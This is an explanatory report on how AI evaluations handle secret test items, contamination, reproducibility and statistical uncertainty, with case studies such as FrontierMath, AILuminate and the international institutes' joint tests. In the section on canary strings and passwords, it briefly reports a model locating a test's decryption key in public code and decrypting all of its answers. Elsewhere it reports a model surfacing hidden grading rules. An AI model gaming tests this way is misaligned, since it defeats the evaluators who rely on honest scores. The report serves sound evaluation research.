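Withholding one part of an evaluation often means withholding another. An evaluator that withholds the items also has to withhold the transcripts, because each transcript contains the pupil's messages. It can still publish a list of the level each numbered conversation reached, which reveals none of the wording but lets readers recompute the interval or compare two chatbots conversation by conversation.

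The research organization Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath, its test of very hard mathematics problems, private but publishes how it runs the test. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the full prompt, the limit on how much text a model may use, the code and a dated list of corrections. Epoch has also released twelve of the problems and logs of models attempting public questions. Readers still cannot tell whether a given private problem is correct.

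### Reasons to withhold

Contamination is the most common reason to keep items secret. A second reason is to avoid helping attackers, who could use a list of phrases that get past a chatbot's safeguards or a set of questions and answers about making a weapon. A third is to protect confidential or personal data. If the tutor's evaluator had used real pupils' chats, a transcript might include a child's account of being bullied, and classmates could recognise the story even without names. Scripted conversations with invented pupils avoid that problem.

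Who should be denied access depends on which of these reasons applies. To prevent contamination, the evaluator has to keep test items from the developer, but only until it retires the test. The evaluator should share a working attack with the developer quickly, so that the developer can fix the weakness, but keep it from the public. It should keep a child's story private even after retiring the test.

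An evaluator's need to report flaws can conflict with its need to test whether they have been fixed. If it reports all 50 phrases it found that defeat a chatbot's safeguards, the developer could train on them and block those phrases without fixing the underlying weakness. The evaluator could share 25 at first and use the other 25 to test the fix.

### The Canadian guidance and tiered reports

According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, governments in the international network agreed in 2025 that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but they did not settle what evaluators should withhold.

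Canada's AI Safety Institute, part of the government department ISED, recommends openness by default in the 2026 paper *What information should AI evaluators share?* At a minimum, evaluators should publish the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. Nearly every score should come with a confidence interval.

ISED's guidance allows "selective disclosure". Evaluators may withhold datasets with safety-critical content, findings that would help attackers, and test sets at risk of contamination. The list omits personal data, though anyone testing with real conversations needs a rule for it. When evaluators withhold a dataset, ISED asks them to explain how they built and validated it, and perhaps to add invented examples.

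The guidance leaves the decision to the evaluator, so a reader may not be able to tell whether the evaluator withheld something to protect the public or to hide a weak method. Evaluators should therefore list each part they withhold, with the reason and the date they expect to release it.

ISED also recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. Kalkar and colleagues propose a more rigid system for licensed evaluators, in which each reader's role determines what they receive.

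| Reader | ISED | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Company under assessment | Detailed findings, including vulnerabilities | Full report |
| Oversight body | Sensitive details, under controls | Full report |
| Regulator or court | Sensitive details, under controls | Full report if the company must take corrective action |
| Panel resolving a dispute | No separate level | The parts relevant to the case |
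| Business using another company's model | No separate level | Findings on its own use, without the developer's secrets |
| Standards bodies and policymakers | Depends on whether they count as trusted | Anonymous patterns across many evaluations |
| Public | Enough to understand the results without aiding misuse | A statement of the evaluation boundary, result and limitations |

The fixed tiers make it harder for the evaluator to hide an awkward finding, because the oversight body always receives the full record. They also serve businesses better. A school authority that bought the tutor would learn how it performed with the authority's own pupils, even if the company that built the underlying model had secrets to protect.

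However, the public would get less information than under the Canadian minimum. The required statement covers the boundary, the result and the limitations, but not the method or conflicts of interest. A university researcher who doubted the tutor's 75% would get only the same information as a parent. Another evaluator would see the evidence only if it sat on a panel reviewing a disputed finding. The tiers would work better with the Canadian minimum as the public level and an extra level for qualified outsiders who want to check the work.

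### How test items get into training data

Developers train models on huge collections of web text, which can include published tests. Even a developer that excludes the original files may pick up the questions from copies, because people reuse public test data in other datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out. A developer can also generate thousands of similar questions from a released set and train on those.

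Some tests are contaminated from the start because their authors built them from public material, which models can learn without any developer seeking out the test. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, and the original repairs are online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the models it probed from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original repair or the exact problem description for some tasks.

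*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four openly released base models, which have not yet had chat training, by giving them a few solved examples and a test question and letting them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers, that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, in one case including a typing error, and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions.

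The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

The 16.6 points that ERNIE lost may overstate or understate how much the leak helped it. The recalculation cut its HumanEval score from 100% to under 4%, though it could almost certainly have solved some of the leaked problems unaided. But the method also misses items that a model learned but did not reproduce exactly.

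Measuring the benefit of exposure requires two models that differ only in what they have seen. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 programming tasks, each with one value to fill in from four options. The right value depended on a private record, so a model that had not seen the record could only guess, with a 25% chance of being right. Singh trained two copies of each model, gave each copy the records for a different half of the tasks, and compared the copies on every task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language.

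Paraphrasing the tasks barely changed this effect. It also persisted, at 2.8 to 5.6 points, when Singh changed the structure of the data in each task. An evaluator therefore can't fix a leaked test by rewording it. But the experiment gives no standard correction to subtract from a score, because the effect varied threefold between just two models, and on most real tests a model can work out some answers without having seen them.

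*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a small model on data that included three copies of six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on a similar amount of clean data.

Scoring rules can leak as well as questions. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, an AI agent benchmark, requires a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but the hidden grading tests check for them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when prompted to list its instructions, listed all four ranges. During normal work, an automatic grader found signs of such hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks for this model and in 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

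### Canary strings, passwords and fresh items

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a test's authors put in each of its files. Developers are supposed to discard any training document that contains it. *Reasons to care about canary strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large test from 2022, and lists five models that have reproduced its string: GPT-4, three versions of Claude, and Gemini 3 Pro.

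Canary strings work only if developers filter for them and people who copy the questions also copy the string. Google instead searches for the text of known test questions, which also catches copies without the string but can miss tests Google doesn't know about. A developer could easily do both. A model that reproduces BIG-bench's string has not necessarily seen the test, because the string was also meant to appear in discussions of the benchmark.

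OpenAI also recommends password-protecting published test data, which deters automatic collection but may not stop a capable model with web access. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how the model found a test's decryption key in public code and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

Rotating items is a stronger remedy, since a model can't have memorised a question that nobody had written when its training ended. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether three leading models could reconstruct parts of newly generated problems when the rest of the problem didn't reveal them. The models succeeded much less often than on older benchmarks, but they still guessed some parts correctly, possibly because the new problems followed a pattern.

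New items cost money, and a new batch may be harder or easier than the last. Anchor items can link the batches, but they have to stay in use for a long time, which makes them more likely to leak.

### Fixing a dataset with a published hash

An evaluator can keep a test secret and still let an auditor check later that it has not changed. Before using the test, the evaluator publishes the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents. Changing even one comma produces a different hash, and building another file with the same hash is infeasible. When the auditor later receives the file, they recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. This lets them detect whether the evaluator dropped items after seeing the scores.

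*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains two refinements. The evaluator adds a secret random number before computing the hash, so that outsiders can't test guesses about the contents. It can also build a Merkle tree by hashing each item separately, then hashing the codes in pairs until one code remains. To prove that one item belongs to a set of *n*, the evaluator reveals that item and about log₂ *n* codes. For a set of 100, it reveals seven codes and keeps the other 99 items secret.

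A hash proves only that the file hasn't changed. The items may be badly written, the developer may have seen them beforehand, or the evaluator may have run a different test. An audit of a few items can catch bad writing if the evaluator doesn't choose the items. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes methods that select the sample using a public random number generated after the evaluator has published the hash. If 10 of 100 items are faulty, a random sample of 20 has about a 90% chance of including at least one faulty item. The evaluator should show the sample to the auditor in confidence, because publishing it would expose the items to contamination.

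### What a held-out set can detect

A held-out set protects the test and can also reveal contamination. Suppose the tutor's evaluator writes 500 new conversations, publishes 400 and holds out 100. A year later, a chatbot reaches level 2 in 85% of the public conversations and 75% of the held-out ones. The standard error of the difference combines the uncertainty in both scores:

√(0.85 × 0.15/400 + 0.75 × 0.25/100) ≈ 0.047

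The 10-point gap is about 2.1 standard errors. If the chatbot were equally good on both sets, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. With only 50 held-out conversations, the standard error would be 6.4 points, and the same gap would be about 1.6 standard errors. Chance would produce that about 12% of the time, so the evaluator would have reason for suspicion but not a firm conclusion.

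Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller set, so publishing more items hardly reduces it. To detect a 5-point gap (85% against 80%) at two standard errors, the evaluator would need about 520 held-out conversations, more than it published. ISED also supports a large held-out set, but for a different reason. It says that only withholding a large proportion of the items substantially reduces the risk, because developers can generate training data from whatever evaluators release.

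The calculation assumes that both sets are equally hard. If the teachers wrote the held-out conversations last and made them trickier, a 10-point gap might be due to difficulty rather than contamination. The evaluator can avoid this by having the teachers write all 500 conversations first, then assigning them to the two sets at random. It can also test a model whose training ended before publication. If that model also does 10 points worse on the held-out set, difficulty is the more likely explanation.

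A small gap between the public and held-out scores does not prove that a model wasn't trained on the public conversations. In Singh's experiment, exposure still helped after the tasks had changed, so such training could also raise the score on held-out conversations that resemble the public ones.

Held-out sets also become less secret with use. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that testing a commercial model means sending every question to the provider, which may store it. For this reason, Epoch AI used another company's servers to test DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Evaluators can do this only when the developer has released the model openly.

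### AILuminate

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the safety test AILuminate, which covers twelve categories of hazard. It has 24,000 prompts in each language, 12,000 for practice and 12,000 for the official test. MLCommons keeps the official prompts private so that developers can't train on them. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice prompts but has to ask for the rest.

According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons then split them into the two sets. If the split was random, the difference between the two scores of a chatbot that responds safely to 90% of prompts would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, so even a one-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance.

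Developers can also prepare with an online practice test. MLCommons' *Technical Users* says the practice test uses the same private grader as the official test and a random sample of about half the benchmark's prompts. Any hidden prompts in that sample pass through the developer's system before the official test. Even if the sample contains none, a developer could use repeated practice runs to tune its chatbot to the grader. Developers may not publish practice results under the MLCommons name, so a buyer who sees a good official result may not know how many practice runs came before it. Publishing that number would help.

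### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a test of unpublished problems written by expert mathematicians. OpenAI had paid for it. In early 2025, Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned held-out set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions.

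The contract barred Epoch from publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. Epoch got permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model and then named OpenAI as its funder, but it didn't explain the ownership and access until the later statement. It could have told the mathematicians earlier that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and it admits that many didn't know. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of the mathematicians believed only Epoch would use their problems.

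In its reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Outsiders can't verify a verbal promise, and a promise not to train still lets a company use the problems in other ways, such as choosing between versions of a model. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer complained that an Epoch official had suggested that the planned held-out set already existed. He also objected that OpenAI would own even those questions. Anyone who has the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them.

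Later results give no clear sign that access raised OpenAI's scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports results for the three easier tiers, where OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of 290 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the other 53. By the formula used for the tutor, that gap is about 1.3 standard errors. With so few held-out problems, a gap would have to reach about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance, so a benefit of several points could go unnoticed.

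On the hardest tier, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems that OpenAI could not see. It solved 55% of those 20 problems, compared with 25% of the 28 that OpenAI could see. Epoch AI does not describe this gap or the previous one as statistically significant. The tutor's formula would put this gap at about 2.2 standard errors, but the formula is unreliable for sets this small. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07.

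The late disclosure was a serious failure even if OpenAI gained nothing from its access. Readers needed to know who owned the test when o3 set a record on it, and the mathematicians needed to know before they agreed to write problems for it. Epoch AI has since disclosed such arrangements next to the results. For example, it publishes Grok 4's score of 2% on the hardest tier and states that xAI paid for the evaluation, without a non-disclosure agreement.

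### Whether to trust a secret test

FrontierMath also shows how long errors can remain in private items. Epoch AI had mathematicians review a random sample of problems a second time and found that about 1 in 20 needed correction. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put known uncorrected errors at 2% and used 10% as a cautious estimate. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of problems.

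An outside reader found a mistake much sooner in one of the few problems Epoch had published. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that the first public example contained a meaningless formula, and that the problem's author thanked the reader for noticing it. Outsiders could not check the private problems this way.

Publishing a benchmark doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it for errors. SWE-bench Verified had been public for about a year and a half, and many people had used it, when OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. OpenAI found flawed tests or descriptions in at least 59% of them. That share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose difficult tasks.

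*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that corrections to FrontierMath raised all scores but left the ranking of models similar. The errors in the secret test had distorted estimates of how much a model could solve more than comparisons between models. If that pattern is common, secret tests are more reliable for comparing models than for deciding whether one meets a pass mark. The tutor's pass mark of 70% would therefore need stronger checking than a ranking of five tutors.

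Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private but publishing its design, meaning what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. They point to the SAT, the American college admissions exam. Its questions are secret, but its publisher releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They place SEAL, a set of leaderboards from the company Scale AI, at the other extreme because it discloses neither its questions nor much of its design.

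Their division makes sense, except that they would also withhold scoring thresholds. A school authority can't defend a decision to parents if the pass mark is secret. The theory they review also gives a reason to publish the rubric. Secrecy helps when developers would use the rules to game the test, but it can backfire when they would use them to improve the product. If the tutor's maker learns that praising wrong answers loses marks and stops the chatbot from doing it, publishing the rubric has improved the product. But if the maker obtains the exact test conversations, it can fix the chatbot's responses to those and leave the fault elsewhere.

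ISED favours having impartial third parties hold the private part of a test, including the government institutes in its own network. However, no type of holder is neutral enough to rely on by itself. Government institutes don't sell AI models, but they can have national interests, as CAISI does when it tests Chinese models. Nonprofits such as Epoch may depend on developers for money. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that sells access to its tests, or advice on them, may shape the tests to favour its customers.

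The terms on which an organization holds the test therefore matter more than what kind of organization it is. No developer whose models are tested should own the test. The holder should publish a record of who has seen which items and when, and a second body with different funders should be able to inspect every item in confidence. For the tutor, a university could audit the held-out conversations each year, and the evaluator could publish the old conversations after replacing them.

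## Running a published evaluation again

Suppose the university that audits the tutor's conversations also runs the whole test itself. It has the 200 conversations, the rubric, the grader's instructions and the code, and it can use the same version of the chatbot. The university's first run puts 128 conversations at level 2, whereas the original evaluator put 150 there.

The original result may be wrong, but the two teams may also have unknowingly run slightly different tests. The university compares the transcripts conversation by conversation. In 14 of the university's conversations, the chatbot stops mid-sentence because its software set a lower limit on reply length. Correcting the limit raises the count to 142. The university then finds that its software had also dropped an opening instruction giving the pupil's age, and restoring it raises the count to 148.

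### Where two runs diverge

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a test that three government institutes each ran in autumn 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B the same problems from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American team got 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. After sharing code and transcripts, they traced the differences to limits on reply length and to how the software extracted the final answer from the reply. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

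Two runs of the same evaluation can also differ by chance. A chatbot picks each word from a list of candidates, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At a temperature of zero it always picks the likeliest word, but its answers can still vary because computers round every sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits would calculate 4 + 4 + 1,000 as 1,010, but 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds away each 4 in turn. The order of addition can depend on how many other requests the provider is processing. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the chatbot picks, and the rest of the reply then follows from that word. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the institutes' network is now called, doesn't quantify this variation in its guide, so evaluators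 have to measure it by repeating runs.

At higher temperatures, the effect depends on the model. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe tests of two openly released models, E and F, on 79 hacking exercises from a set called Intercode. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score fell by about 39%, while Model F's changed little. The likely reason is that Model F's other settings ruled out very unlikely words at any temperature. A second team therefore needs all the sampling settings, since the temperature alone could mislead it. (The closing recommendations name F as the sensitive model, which contradicts the results.)

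The same tests measured several other differences that could arise between two teams:

- **Prompt format.** Two alternative prompts lowered Model E's average on Intercode from 67.5% to about 62%. One of them lowered Model F's from 56.5% to 50.8%. An analysis that pooled all the runs found no significant effect of the prompt, so part of these drops may be chance.
- **Tools.** Removing the tool for running Python programs had no significant effect on success, because the models ran Python from the command line instead. But the detour raised the amount of text they processed on Intercode roughly 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. A team that lacked the tool and also set a tight length limit could see a much lower score, even if neither change mattered much alone.
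- **Length limit.** Doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues caution that more capable models may make better use of the room.
- **Test machines.** Both models failed one exercise in all ten attempts. In the transcript, the test machine could not reach a file on the internet that opened normally in a browser. A team with different network settings might have got a different score from the same models.

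Test software can also shift a result when the tasks stay the same, as it did for METR's estimate of o3's time horizon.

The effort spent on elicitation, or drawing out a model's ability, can matter more than any of these. In the 2024 exercise, the three institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. They scored it with F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it contains. The British team used basic instructions and got 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent time refining detailed instructions and got 82.7. Each score is correct for its own conditions, so a second team that gets 73 where the first got 83 hasn't refuted the first result unless it put in the same effort.

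Sometimes the model itself has changed. The International Network warns that providers can change a model's configuration, and that the same model may have materially different abilities on different providers, for example because one serves a compressed copy. Retiring a model is worse because it makes reruns impossible, as METR found with some older models.

Changing the grader can also change the score, even when the transcripts stay the same. For example, a new version of the grader rated 138 of the tutor's conversations at level 2 instead of 150.

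### Variation between items, runs and graders

Once two teams run the same test, the remaining uncertainty has three main sources: which items the evaluator happened to choose, how the chatbot happened to reply, and how strict the grader happened to be. If these are independent, then roughly

variance of the score = *I*/*n* + *R*/(*n* × *r*) + *G*/*g*

Here *n* is the number of items, *r* the number of runs of each item, and *g* the number of graders who each mark everything. *I* measures how much the chance of success differs between items, *R* how much the result on one item varies between runs, and *G* how much graders differ in overall strictness. The standard error is the square root of the total.

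Suppose 140 of the tutor's conversations always reach level 2, 40 never do, and 20 do so half the time. The average is 75%. *R* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the conversations, where *p* is each one's chance of success. Only the 20 uncertain ones contribute, so *R* is 20 × 0.25/200, or 0.025. *I*, the variance of those chances, is 0.1625. Leaving graders aside for the moment, the formula gives these standard errors:

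| Design | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| 200 conversations, 1 run | 3.1 |
| 200 conversations, 2 runs | 3.0 |
| 200 conversations, 10 runs | 2.9 |
| 400 conversations, 1 run | 2.2 |

Running the same 200 conversations twice takes as much chatbot time as running 400 conversations once, but it hardly improves the estimate because more runs shrink only the second term. An evaluator who wants to know how the tutor handles pupils' conversations in general needs more conversations.

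For a reproduction, the first term drops out because both teams use the same items. The standard error of the difference between two single runs is √(2 × 0.025/200), or 1.6 points, which is about three conversations. The university's final count of 148 is within one standard error of the original 150. Its first count of 128 was about seven standard errors away, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance.

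Repeated runs matter more for AI agents, which take many steps and can go wrong at each. On Intercode, Model F passed some attempts and failed others on 57% of the exercises, and Model E did so on 49%. By a rough calculation, variation between runs could make up up to half of the total variance for Model F, compared with 13% for the tutor. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. This follows from the formula, in which five runs remove 80% of the second term and ten remove only another 10%.

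Adding runs or items does not reduce the third term. If teachers' strictness typically moves the score by 3 points, using a single teacher to grade raises the tutor's standard error to 4.3 points. Even with 2,000 conversations, it would exceed 3 points. Using more graders would reduce it, as would better agreement on the rubric. If both teams use the same AI grader, its strictness cancels out when they compare scores, but each score still includes the grader's bias.

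### Confidence intervals and paired tests

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The interval runs from about 74% to 89% for a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and from about 83% to 94% for one that answers 90 correctly. Both intervals use the Wilson method, which works better near 0% and 100% than the simpler formula applied to the tutor earlier.

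The two intervals overlap. If each model had answered a different set of questions, the 7-point difference would have a standard error of 4.8, and chance would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. Readers often conclude from the overlap that the models might be equally good, which would be reasonable in that case.

But both models answered the same 100 questions, so the evaluator can compare them question by question. Suppose the second model got everything right that the first did, plus seven more. The 93 questions on which they had the same result don't help determine which is better. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of the other seven. The probability that one model would win all seven is then 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016. That is fairly strong evidence that the second model is better on these questions.

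The totals alone can't show this. If the second model had gained 12 questions and lost 5, it would also have scored 90, but the same test would give a *p*-value of 0.14. Evaluators therefore need to publish the result for each item, even when the items themselves are secret. The test also assumes that the outcomes on the seven questions are independent. If the first model failed all seven because a server was down for a minute, the result isn't evidence of a difference between the models.

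A paired comparison also raises doubts about whether the mathematics results in the 2024 exercise were aligned after Singapore's correction, as the institutes described them. The British score was still 1.6 points below the American one. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the British run had about 69 wrong answers and the American run about 48. If the two runs never failed on the same problem, the *p*-value for this gap would be about 0.06. Some problems are harder than others, so the runs probably shared many failures, which would lower the *p*-value. With 40 shared failures, it would be below 0.001. A small difference in method therefore probably remained. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight worked examples, which may be why their scores were closer.

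### The three joint tests

That exercise was the first of three that the network has published. The second and third added languages, safety tests and AI agents.

| Exercise | Models and tasks | Languages | Who ran the models | Evidence on differences between sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and a multilingual test | 14 in the multilingual test | US, UK and Singapore; US alone for the multilingual test | 6.5 points in mathematics before debugging; 9.4 in reading, with different prompts |
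| Second, February 2025: safety | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on 699 prompts about five kinds of harm | 10 | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language | Repeat runs judged "sufficiently consistent" |
| Second, February 2025: hacking | Mistral Large on 40 tasks and 13,000 prompts | English, with Korean and Japanese comparisons | UK | One main site |
| Third, July 2025: leaks and fraud | Two unnamed agents on 156 tasks | 9 | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | The variations changed the model or its settings |
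| Third, July 2025: hacking | Models E and F on 119 tasks | English | UK, EU and Australia | Shared starting settings; pooled analysis |

The pilot gives the clearest evidence on how far sites can differ, partly because the institutes had not yet agreed on a method. They agreed on the prompts and software for the second exercise's hacking tests beforehand. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this made review faster. The UK then ran those tests for everyone, and Singapore ran most of the safety tests. This was efficient, but it left no scores from a second site that could expose a mistake in the first site's software.

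Japan and Australia provided a partial check in the second exercise by repeating the Japanese and Mandarin tests with slightly different computing set-ups (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore also ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice. The phrase "sufficiently consistent" refers to those repeat runs but has no number or threshold attached, so a reader cannot tell whether it means a difference of half a point or five points.

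The third exercise shows how two institutes can report different scores for what appears to be the same run. Canada reports one agent's pass rate in English as 57.1% in its analysis of Farsi, while France reports it as 60% in its analysis of French. The institutes may have used different denominators. A score of 57.1% is 89 passes out of 156 tasks, and excluding eight tasks as impossible to judge would raise it to 60%.

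Each language in that exercise was tested in a single run of 156 tasks, so a pass rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 8 percentage points. Many differences between languages fall within that range. Because the tasks were translations of each other, a paired test could detect smaller differences between languages if the translations were equally good, but often they weren't. Some translated tools stopped working, and Canada concluded that agents sometimes seemed safer in Farsi because they were less able to carry out the harmful request.

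Disagreement between AI graders and people also rose, from at most 19% for any language in the second exercise to between 15% and 41% in the third. Seah and colleagues warn that the two exercises are not directly comparable, because the models, risks, languages and amounts of data differed, but they expect the general pattern to hold. A change in the annotation process may also have contributed. Human annotators could see the AI grader's verdict in the second exercise, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, whereas the institutes kept the verdicts off the main annotation sheet in the third.

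Singapore and South Korea have since followed up on one part of the third exercise. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test consisting of 12 routine office and web tasks. Both institutes contributed scenarios, tools and scoring criteria.

### Official guidance on running tests

In July 2026, the network completed its first best-practice guide, which it presented in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI issued as a draft in January 2026. The guide takes three principles for designing a protocol from the draft: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. It also refers evaluators to the draft for more detail on settings, code and testing agents. The guide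 mainly covers automated tests of what models can do, and it goes further than the draft on elicitation.

The first two principles can conflict. The network partly resolves this by separating how a model produces answers from how the evaluator scores them. Scoring has to stay the same, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. By that standard, the three SQuAD scores are useful for measuring how much elicitation adds, but they can't be compared as measures of one model's ability.

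The network recommends dividing the items into three separate sets to stop elicitation from inflating the result. The evaluator uses two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. This protects well against fitting the test to the model, but it makes the final score less precise. If the tutor's evaluator kept only 50 of its 200 conversations for the final score, the 95% interval would widen from about 6 points either way to 12. The network adds that these percentages are rules of thumb and that the absolute size of each set matters more. For a small test, it would be better to tune on a few dozen conversations and keep the rest for the final score.

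The guide also recommends running each item several times, calculating beforehand how many items the test needs, and doing small pilot runs before the full one. It does not cover what evaluators with little money should do first. The variance formula gives a partial answer. A short pilot with a few repeats of each item shows how large *R* is. If *R* is small, as for the tutor, the money should go to new items.

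These recommendations have some legal relevance because, according to the guide, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility and both internal and external validity.

### The record a second team needs

The university solved its puzzle because it had the original transcripts and code. Besides the items, rubric, prompts, code and raw outputs, a rerun requires details that are easy to leave out:

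- the model's provider and the date of the test
- the temperature and other sampling settings, the reasoning effort and the length limits
- the tools and the set-up of the test machines
- the exact versions of the items, the code and the grader
- the number of runs and the result of each
- logs of the grader's work as well as the model's

Most published results come with very little of this. *Evaluation Cards*, released in June 2026, combines about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks in one database. It attaches four signals to them:

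- **Reproducibility** checks whether the settings needed for a rerun are present.
- **Completeness** measures how much of a 28-field description of the benchmark has been filled in.
- **Provenance** identifies who reported the result and which known risks the benchmark carries.
- **Comparability** flags scores that differ by more than 5% between set-ups or between organizations, and lists the settings that differ.

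In the reproducibility check, 96.5% of results lacked at least one required field. The length limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. The plan and the limits of the evaluation were missing from every agent test. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied about 17%.

These figures probably overstate the problem in one respect, because the database collects results from leaderboards and other repositories, and a setting reported in the original paper may be lost before it reaches the database. They probably also understate it, because the check is very lenient. An ordinary test passes if it states the temperature and the length limit, even with no information about hardware or random seeds, so a result could pass and still be impossible to rerun.

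Few results can be compared with a second score, because 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark have scores from only one party. Among 181 groups of results in which several organizations reported the same measure, 52% differed by more than the threshold. These differences are not necessarily meaningful, because the threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores chance. Two runs of a 100-question test can easily differ by 5 points by chance, but a gap of that size on GSM8K almost certainly means that the teams ran the evaluation differently.

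### Models that outsiders cannot reach

The joint tests mostly used models whose weights anyone can download, so others can rerun the tests as long as someone keeps a copy. Many of the most important evaluations are of models that only a developer can run, including unreleased models and versions with their safeguards switched off. A university can't repeat AISI's hacking tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, however complete the report is.

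Giving a second evaluator the same access is the best substitute. In the 2024 pilot, Singapore's 89.9% did not look wrong until two other teams got higher scores. A second team is likely to expose such mistakes if it writes its own software instead of copying the first team's code, errors included. It can also try new items. But this roughly doubles the cost, and the developer has to agree.

Checking released logs costs much less than running the evaluation again. Outsiders can recount the results, regrade the transcripts and look for technical faults. The institutes found the cause of Singapore's low score by comparing logs, and a transcript showed that a test machine couldn't reach its file. Logs can't show what the model would have done with a better prompt or on another day, and an evaluator could leave out runs that went badly. Logs may also contain secret test items or working attacks,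 in which case an auditor would have to read them in confidence.

In a supervised rerun, the outsider chooses the items and watches while the developer or the original evaluator operates the model. Even a small sample can be informative if the outsider compares individual results. Suppose an auditor picks 50 of the tutor's 200 conversations at random and has them run again. Given the variation assumed earlier, about two or three verdicts should change by chance. Eight or more would change only about 0.3% of the time, so the auditor would then have good reason to think that something about the system or the test had changed. Comparing only the two totals could miss this, because conversations that improved would offset those that got worse.

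In a supervised rerun, the auditor still has to trust the operator about which model is running. A developer could supply a more careful version for the occasion. Choosing the test items at the last minute makes it harder to prepare for them, but doesn't prove which model is running. Logs from the developer's systems could help, if the auditor is allowed to see them.

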